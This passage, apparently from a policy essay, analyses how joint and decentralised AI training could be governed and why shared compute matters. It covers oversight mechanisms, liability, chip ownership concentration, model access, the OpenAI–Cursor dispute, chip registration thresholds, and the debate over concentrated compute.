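Whistleblower schemes suit cases where one organisation hides its training across many sites. The organisation needs people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them could report it. Rahman suggests copying a US financial-crime programme that pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. Such a scheme would help less with a public joint run, where there may be no secret to reveal, though an insider could still report a hidden backdoor or a false compute figure.

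Inspectors could visit suspected sites at short notice. The United States and Russia allowed 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022, so even rival governments can agree to such visits. Finding one site might lead inspectors to the others. Inspecting a run with hundreds of participants would be much harder, particularly if some machines were in private homes and the training could continue without them.

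Export controls work earlier, by limiting who can buy advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Kryś and colleagues expect them to remain useful because training in several places doesn't reduce the total amount of computing required. Rahman supports this with his finding that scattered training usually needs more hardware. But sellers can't easily verify what happens to a chip after delivery, and smugglers can send it through another country. Export controls also don't stop anyone from downloading a jointly trained model once its weights are public.

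Rahman doesn't recommend limiting home internet speeds or monitoring internet traffic to find hidden training. Speed limits would burden everyone, and he expects traffic monitoring to fail against a determined developer.

### Whether joint training would spread dangerous abilities

Kryś and colleagues say decentralised AI could become one of the main ways powerful abilities spread, along with better training methods and more efficient hardware. The worry is that a group could train a model that helps people make weapons or attack computer systems, with no company able to restrict its use.

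Current jointly trained models add very little danger by the test of marginal risk, which Kryś and colleagues take from Kapoor and colleagues (2024). Anyone can already download Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 80 times as much compute to train as Covenant-72B. Someone looking for a model to misuse would therefore have little reason to choose Covenant-72B.

Publishing a model's weights, rather than training it jointly, puts it beyond its developer's control. The organisers of Covenant-72B chose its data and design, and lost control over its use when they published the weights, as Meta did with Llama. If participants instead kept the weights in a form that none of them could extract, they could still restrict access to the model, though they might not agree to do so.

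The marginal risk would rise if companies stopped releasing strong open-weight models while joint runs kept improving, or if joint runs overtook the best open models. Kryś and colleagues think government intervention may be unnecessary if joint models stay far behind the frontier and society develops good defences.

Joint fine-tuning could pose a risk sooner than joint training from scratch, because a group can start from a strong open-weight model and improve it with much less compute. But a malicious person can already fine-tune such a model on rented chips without recruiting strangers. Joint fine-tuning would add significant risk only if the work required more compute than a small group could afford. Even then, INTELLECT-2's small gains suggest that extra participants don't guarantee a much more capable model.

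With this test, a regulator who compares each new model only with the one before may approve a series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. If five models in a row each raise the risk by 10 per cent, the total increase is 61 per cent. Regulators should therefore also compare joint models with a fixed level of danger that they consider unacceptable.

### Who is responsible for a jointly trained model

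A company that trains a model across its own sites is responsible for testing it and reporting incidents. For a jointly trained model, those duties could fall on the organiser, the validator, all the contributors or nobody.

The EU has partly addressed who is responsible for a model that several parties develop together. The AI Act places most duties on a model's provider. Under guidelines from July 2025, the provider of a jointly developed model is typically the group's coordinator or the group itself, depending on the facts and the contracts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that the guidelines aren't legally binding, but they will guide enforcement.

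Covenant AI, whose researchers led the Covenant-72B run, would be the obvious candidate for the model's provider in the EU. The model can generate text and was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the European Commission considers such a model general-purpose. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B fall below this level. The extra duties for systemic risk would not apply to Covenant-72B. Some of the ordinary duties might not apply either, because the guidelines include exemptions for certain models with free and open-source licences.

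Responsibility can also pass to someone who modifies the model later. According to the law firm Freshfields, they become the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for Covenant-72B is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the model learned online from a billion tokens every five hours, as in the earlier example, it would pass this threshold in about 76 days, provided that regulators added up the compute from each cycle.

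SB 53 applies to developers who train models above its threshold, so its effect on joint runs depends on whether participants' compute is counted together or separately. If 17 participants contributed equally to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, each would supply about 6 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. A law that counted them separately would not cover the model, so it needs to count the total and assign the duties to someone who can carry them out.

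An organiser is usually best placed to test the model because it has the saved versions and can delay publication. Participants could share the cost by setting aside part of the network's income for independent testers. Reporting incidents is harder once the weights are public, since neither the organiser nor the participants can see what people do with their copies.

Deciding who should pay for harm is a separate problem. If a backdoor in a jointly trained model caused a hospital's software to fail, Gauntlet's timestamped records might help an investigator find the update that introduced it. But participants don't have to identify themselves, so the records may lead only to an anonymous account. Even with a name, the investigator would have to show that this update caused the failure, even though the model had been through thousands of rounds of averaging.

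Making every participant liable for all the harm would help victims, but few people would lend a graphics card if they could lose their home as a result. It would be fairer to hold participants liable only for their own updates, though victims might get nothing if the attacker was anonymous. A network could hold back part of each participant's pay as a deposit, as the Open Inference Market does, but a backdoor might not be discovered for years and could cause far more damage than the deposit covered.

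Holding the organiser liable seems the most workable arrangement for current runs, perhaps with compulsory insurance. The organiser sets the rules for joining and decides when to publish, so it can do more than anyone else to prevent harm. A fully decentralised run would have no organiser. Regulators could treat the group of participants as the provider, but a group with no offices, staff or money could not test the model or compensate anyone.

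## Whether broad access can be protected from data-centre owners

Data-centre owners could one day restrict capable AI or charge far more for it, whether to raise profits, to weaken a competitor or because a government told them to. Supporters of shared compute claim that many people could keep using capable AI even then. For that to be true, five things have to hold:

1. Enough hardware stays in other hands.
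2. Good weights stay available.
3. The alternative isn't too much worse or too much more expensive.
4. No small group takes over the shared network.
5. The law lets people own and share hardware, and limits how suddenly suppliers can cut them off.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022.

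The remaining 29 per cent is still about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, out of the roughly 20 million that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and roughly half of its computing that year went to inference for around a billion users. On those figures, the chips outside the five companies could run inference for more than six services of that size.

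Few of those chips are available for this purpose, though. Many belong to Chinese companies, to SpaceX, which now owns xAI, or to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents chips from some smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers, so the five largest owners control more chips than they own.

However, the estimates cover only data-centre chips, not the graphics cards in people's homes. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak 8-bit speed, and by that measure an RTX 4090 is about a third as fast as an H100. A million of these cards would add about 330,000 H100-equivalents.

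Most of the companies that build the leading models depend on these owners too:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Mostly Microsoft's, Oracle's and CoreWeave's |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Presumably mostly Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Mostly Amazon's and Google's |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Presumably mostly Meta's |
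| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Mostly its own |

These are middle estimates with wide ranges, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. They matter because data-centre owners can refuse to rent to model developers, just as developers can refuse customers. So far the owners have preferred to rent to their competitors. SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google, and Anthropic reportedly pays it $1.25 billion a month, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*.

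The trend favours the largest buyers. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. Data centres also compete with home users for memory. Kryś and colleagues point out that ultra-fast memory often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. In December 2025 the memory maker Micron announced that it would close its consumer brand, Crucial, to concentrate on larger customers. Everyone else's total compute has almost certainly grown as well, because the world's stock of chips is growing so fast. But people will probably judge an alternative against what the leading services can do at the time.

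### What an alternative would cost

OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how much hardware an alternative would need. If about 870,000 H100-equivalents serve a billion people, a country of 10 million needs about 8,700. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s by the same measure, and *DumpsterCluster* gives its price as $75,000, so the chips would cost about $290 million, or $29 per person. The country would also have to pay for buildings, electricity and staff, and replace the chips every few years, but a government could easily afford this.

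Several governments have started something like this, mostly for researchers and companies. Since 2024, the United States has piloted a National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on public and donated machines. California's SB 53, which regulates large training runs, also set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. The European Commission's February 2025 plan was much larger, with several "gigafactories" of about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip were only as fast as an H100, one such site could serve about 115 million people at OpenAI's 2025 level.

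A public cluster would protect people from a company, but not from their own government, which could close it, reserve it for favoured users or read what people ask it. It may also have no capacity left for the public if researchers already use it all.

Local ownership avoids some of these problems. At the same level of use, a cooperative of 10,000 people would need about 8.7 H100-equivalents, or four B200s, which would cost $30 per member. The members would own the machines and could vote on which models to run. But they would have to keep paying while a large supplier offered a better service for less, and many would probably leave. A cooperative is more likely to last if its members have another reason to want it, such as keeping medical or legal records on their own machines.

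### Whether good weights stay available

A few companies release most of the strong open-weight models, and any of them could stop. People also rely heavily on one website, Hugging Face, to find and download these models. According to Nvidia, more than 18 million people use the site to share more than 3 million models. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the site's owner for $12.93 billion.

Fortune (2026) reports that in 2025 Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment that would have made Nvidia its largest minority shareholder, because the founders wanted the platform to stay independent. Nvidia promises that the platform will remain open to models from every developer and that nobody will need Nvidia chips to use it.

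Nvidia has good reason to keep much of this promise, since people who run open models need chips and many buy Nvidia's. Its interests are less clear when a model runs better on a competitor's hardware. Although nobody has shown that it plans to, Nvidia could favour its own products without removing anything, for example through search rankings or by testing new models on its own chips first.

Mirrored copies protect cheaply against losing the site. A thousand models the size of Covenant-72B would take up 145 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which fits on eight 20-terabyte disks. Libraries and universities in different countries could each keep a set and publish checksums so that users can detect altered copies. Anyone with a 60 Mbps connection could download one of these models in about five and a half hours.

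But mirrors can't supply new models. If companies stopped releasing weights, the copies would gradually become outdated, and someone else would have to train replacements. A public cluster could do more of this training than its size suggests. One with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed would perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the cluster could do that much computing in about 11 days.

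A public project would need computing power for experiments as well as for the final training run. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments. The project would also need skilled staff and good data. A government that paid for a strong model might still decide on safety grounds not to publish it.

The computer scientist Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* for a research commons with enough money to compete. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and he doesn't want openness regardless of the risks. But he objects to a few private companies deciding who can work at the frontier. The commons could choose which models to publish and which to offer only through supervised access.

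Joint training is the other source of new weights, and it depends least on any one government or company continuing to pay. It is still far behind the frontier, but Epoch AI expects better methods and hardware to stop it from falling very far behind.

### How good the alternative has to be

People don't need to use an alternative for it to hold down a supplier's price. They only need to be able to switch. The most that a supplier can charge a customer who has another option is

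highest price = cost of the alternative + extra value of the better model

Suppose a million tokens from the best model save a small company $10 of work, while a million from an open-weight model save it $7 and cost $1 to produce. The best model's supplier can charge at most $4 per million tokens, which is the $1 cost of the open-weight tokens plus the extra $3 of work saved. At any higher price, the company does better with the open-weight model. If the open-weight model saved only $2 of work, the limit would be $9.

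This protects only customers who can switch. Suppose the supplier has 100 customers, each buying a million tokens, and serving each one costs it $1. If it charges each customer $4, it keeps them all and makes $300. If it charges just under $10, it loses everyone who can switch but makes almost $9 from each of the others. If only ten can switch, the higher price brings in about $810, so the supplier will choose it. The lower price is more profitable only if at least two thirds of the customers can switch.

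A supplier that can charge each customer a different price can offer discounts only to those who might leave and charge the rest full price. An alternative that only skilled programmers can use would then help no one else.

The alternative therefore needs easy-to-use software and spare machines more than it needs regular users. Keeping spare machines idle is expensive, so it makes sense to use hardware that already has another use. Gaming cards and university clusters are good candidates if their owners agree in advance to lend them in an emergency.

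People also need time to switch. OpenAI normally gives six months' notice before it shuts down a widely available model, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). After the shutdown, requests for the old model return an error. Customers' fine-tuned versions stop working the same day, because the customers never had the weights.

The replacements can change a customer's costs a great deal. Take a small business that uses GPT-5 mini to sort documents, with 100 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens a month:

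| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, until December 2026 | $0.25 / $2.00 | $65 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, the recommended replacement | $1.00 / $5.00 | $200 |
| GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model | $0.10 / $0.50 | $20 |

The business saves money if Luna is good enough, and its bill triples if it needs Terra. Terra is newer and more capable, so the increase isn't evidence that OpenAI is abusing its position. But the business can't choose to keep the model it had, as it could with an open-weight model.

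An alternative has much less influence over the quality of the models that data-centre owners offer. A supplier that keeps its best model for itself, or sells it only to a few partners, loses nothing when other people run weaker ones. The gap in quality would also widen if good answers needed much more computing. The fallback is therefore most useful for everyday work such as drafting, translation and ordinary programming, where an older model does well enough, and least useful in research or security, where people compete on having the best model.

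### Who controls a shared network

People can share the machines in a network without sharing control of it. Someone still has to match requests to machines, judge the work, update the software and pay people, and a data-centre owner could try to take over any of these jobs.

One way a data-centre owner could gain influence over a distributed network is by contributing computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, the owner of a leading data centre could match the computing power of Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, by diverting a third of a per cent of that site's capacity. If a network allocated credentials or votes in proportion to computing power, an owner who did this would receive about half of them.

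Data-centre owners could also buy control of a network. Templar runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in its own token and gives more weight to validators with more tokens behind them. In organisations that vote by token, a few holders often own much of the supply and most of the others don't vote. If a network's tokens were worth $1 billion and the holders of only a fifth of them voted, a newcomer could outvote them all with slightly more than $200 million of tokens, or with far less if some large holders already agreed with it. That sum is less than half a per cent of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026, although buying so many tokens would push up their price.

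Lin and Zhang avoid making a token necessary in the Open Inference Market. Their plan divides control into four powers, which the operator hands over in stages:

| Stage | Power | How the operator hands it over | Evidence the operator must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owning the machines | Independent owners supply graphics cards | Share of jobs that they serve, with costs and failure rates |
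| 2 | Writing the history | Both sides sign a receipt for each job, and the receipts go into a public log | Samples that anyone can check, and any missing or conflicting records |
| 3 | Judging the work | Outside auditors check jobs chosen at random | How often they catch cheating and how often they wrongly accuse |
| 4 | Releasing payment | Several operators accept the same receipts and rules | Payments between operators and the results of disputes |

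The third stage shows how a rule can replace trust in the operator. To decide whether to audit a job, the software combines the job's receipt with a random number that becomes public later, and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. With an audit rate of one in a thousand, it audits the job if the value is below 0.001. Anyone can repeat the calculation from the public log, so the operator can't secretly choose which owners to audit.

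BeeNet, the live network that Lin and Zhang tested, is still at the first stage. The operator says it runs the audits and keeps earnings in internal credits. Participants therefore have to trust the operator with all the other powers, as they have to trust Pluralis or the validator in Covenant-72B.

The plan leaves out two other forms of control, the power to change the software, which can alter every rule in the table, and access to customers. Lin and Zhang expect that as more owners join, queues will shorten and prices will fall, attracting more customers and then more owners. The same process could leave one gateway with nearly all the demand, as has happened with other online marketplaces. At the fourth stage an owner could take their receipts and reputation to another operator, but this helps only if that operator has enough work to offer.

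Lin and Zhang borrow several of their rules from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities managed shared resources. The resources that lasted tended to have clear boundaries, monitors who answered to the users, penalties that grew with repeated offences, cheap ways to settle disputes, and several layers of organisation. In the Open Inference Market, admission tests set the boundary, audits provide the monitoring, and penalties rise from suspension to loss of earnings.

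The match is incomplete in an important way, because Ostrom also found that most of the people affected by the rules could take part in changing them, and Lin and Zhang describe no procedure for this, such as a vote. Her communities also consisted mostly of people who shared a place and expected to deal with one another for years, such as farmers on the same irrigation system, whereas an anonymous graphics card owner can leave or return under a new name at any time.

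Leaving is also the participants' best protection. If the software and the weights are public, unhappy members can take their machines and start a copy of the network. They would lose their pending pay and many of their customers, so a threat to leave is more convincing when it comes from a group. Members don't have this option in a network whose weights can't be extracted.

### Losing access by contract

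OpenAI's dispute with the code editor Cursor shows how quickly a supplier can threaten to withdraw. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in mid-August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November, 76 days later, and would give it no new ones in the meantime.

OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It also cited its responsibility for how customers used Astra, its next model. The contract let it cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed hands. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) also describes a commercial advantage, since OpenAI sells a competing coding tool, Codex. OpenAI may have had both motives, which makes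 such cases hard for an outsider to judge.

OpenAI extended access beyond the deadline and never cut it off. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the company then announced a new agreement on 2 December, which kept its models in the editor, by then renamed Grok Build, and added Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections on how people use the models, but the companies gave few details and OpenAI didn't explain why it had changed its mind.

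Cursor was in an unusually strong position because it had its own Composer model, offered models from other suppliers, and had a new owner with large data centres. Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's existing models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. A small company without these advantages would have had much less to bargain with, and the law would probably not have helped it, because OpenAI was using a right under the contract.

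### What the law could add

Competition law can sometimes stop a company from gaining control of something its competitors need. In October, Stan (2026) wrote in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department is looking into whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. Officials have also asked about Nvidia's other investments, its sales practices and whether it has pressured customers, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

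The inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to nothing. It also shows how slow this remedy can be. The wider investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden and was still open in late 2026, while Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. A court can order a company to sell a business years after buying it, but by then users may have no alternative.

Rules on switching work faster because they apply before anyone proves abuse. The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move their data and software to another provider, and from January 2027 it bans charges for switching. This would help a company that runs an open-weight model on rented chips much more than one that has built its product around GPT-6, because no other provider can be made to supply the same model.

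A duty to serve would go further. Many countries require railways or telephone companies to accept any customer on published terms. A similar rule could ban the largest AI suppliers from refusing a customer merely for being a competitor. But suppliers need to refuse customers who misuse their models, and a strict duty would make that harder. A more practical rule might require suppliers to give written reasons and a minimum notice period, with an independent body to hear urgent appeals. A supplier could still cut off a dangerous user immediately and defend the decision afterwards.

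### Whether chip registration would reach ordinary owners

The law could also make sharing harder. Scher and colleagues (2025), who want an international agreement to prevent the early development of superintelligent AI, propose special controls on any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. On the 8-bit measure, this would affect the owners in earlier examples as follows:

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Over the limit? |
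|---|---|---|
| Home user with one RTX 4090 | 0.33 | No |
| University with 50 RTX 4090s | 17 | Yes, if the cards count as one group |
| Covenant-72B participant with eight B200s | 18 | Yes |
| 60 home users with an RTX 4090 each, training together | 20 | Only if the limit applies to the whole network |

Even if home cards doubled in speed every three years, an ordinary owner's single card wouldn't reach the limit for about 17 years. Small institutions are much closer to the limit and are the most likely to run a shared service. Registration alone would be a small burden for them, but having to install monitoring equipment or move their chips to an approved site could end the service.

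The limit does restrict training. Sixteen H100s running for a year at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of what Covenant-72B needed. About 50 such groups would need a year together to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A limit applied to each owner separately therefore still allows joint training, but applying it to whole networks would also cover people who contribute a single gaming card.

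Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten debated the same problem when discussing Plan A, another proposal for controlling AI chips. One reader quoted a passage that allows for consumer chips to be capped, or redesigned so they can't train AI, if production seems likely to reach about twice its current level. Some thought this was harmless because training on gaming cards would cost around ten times as much. Others replied that graphics and AI both rely on multiplying large tables of numbers, so there is no clear line between the two kinds of chip.

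Pluralis-8B gives the second group some support, because its run relied partly on gaming cards and was nearly two thirds as efficient as a group of H100s. The gap might be bigger for larger models, which need more memory and faster connections.

One reader would accept restrictions only on machines too powerful to run at home, and only if the limit rose as technology improved. A rising limit would protect owners of home computers, but if some level of AI ability is dangerous, it stays dangerous when those computers become fast enough to produce it.

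### Concentrated compute as a danger and as a safeguard

Worries about concentrated compute often start from the incentives that governments and companies have to treat people well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states and economies have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI could do most of the work, that incentive would weaken even if nobody set out to seize power. *The Intelligence Curse* (Laine and Drago, 2025) compares this to countries that depend on oil revenue and have little reason to invest in their citizens. Kryś and colleagues cite both works and suggest that cheap, collectively owned models could help.

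Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) explains why the market may not correct the concentration of AI compute by itself. Computers became smaller and more widely owned after the 1970s, but the best AI models have needed ever larger data centres. The few organisations that can afford these data centres might capture all the value from them.

This is a strong argument for spreading power, but a weaker one for spreading small models. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 100,000 times the computing power of the university with 50 graphics cards. If income came to depend on how much AI someone controls, a home model would not make its owner the equal of such a company. People might get more from a share in the large data centres, through taxes or public ownership, than from a graphics card. But the card lets them get information, write and organise without a company's permission,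 which matters a great deal if the company or the government turns against them.

The case for concentrating compute is that somebody has to be able to stop a dangerous model. Epoch AI notes that many proposals for regulating AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind the frontier. Misuse also becomes more likely as more people have access. If five companies each have a 1 per cent chance of allowing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 5 per cent. With 10,000 groups at 0.01 per cent each, it is about 63 per cent.

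These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats all disasters as equal. If one of five companies took control of a government, there might be nobody strong enough to resist it, whereas one of 10,000 small groups would face 9,999 others, many with equally good models. That is reassuring for threats that defenders can counter, such as attacks on software, but much less so for an engineered disease, which could spread before anyone responded. The disagreement depends largely on whether defence can keep up with attack. It also depends on how far people trust those who would control the large sites, because concentrated compute makes oversight possible but is as easy for a bad government to control as for a good one.

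The two sides disagree less about running ordinary models than about training the most powerful ones. Governments could watch the largest training sites closely and leave small machines alone, which would allow the cheap fallback described above. This compromise works only while the models people can run at home are not dangerous and joint training stays small.

In the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers also tries to combine local control with central limits. He would let the institutions that understand each field govern how people use AI in it, so doctors' professional bodies might set the rules in medicine and open-source communities in software. States, acting together where necessary, would handle problems that no single profession can, such as protecting the weights of the most powerful models and deciding which abilities are too dangerous. The technology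 writer Belshaw calls this arrangement "bounded decentralisation" in *The concentration of power in AI labs*.

Chalmers admits that this wouldn't stop a few labs from controlling the most powerful models. He hopes that labs will find it harder to capture the many institutions they have to satisfy than to capture one regulator. He also thinks that community-run models will never match the labs' own.

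He may be right, but an alternative doesn't have to match the best model to be useful. A medical association that could move its members to an open-weight model would have a better chance of getting a lab to accept its rules than one without an alternative. It would need the hardware, weights and staff ready before a dispute began, and its members would have to pay for them even in years without one.
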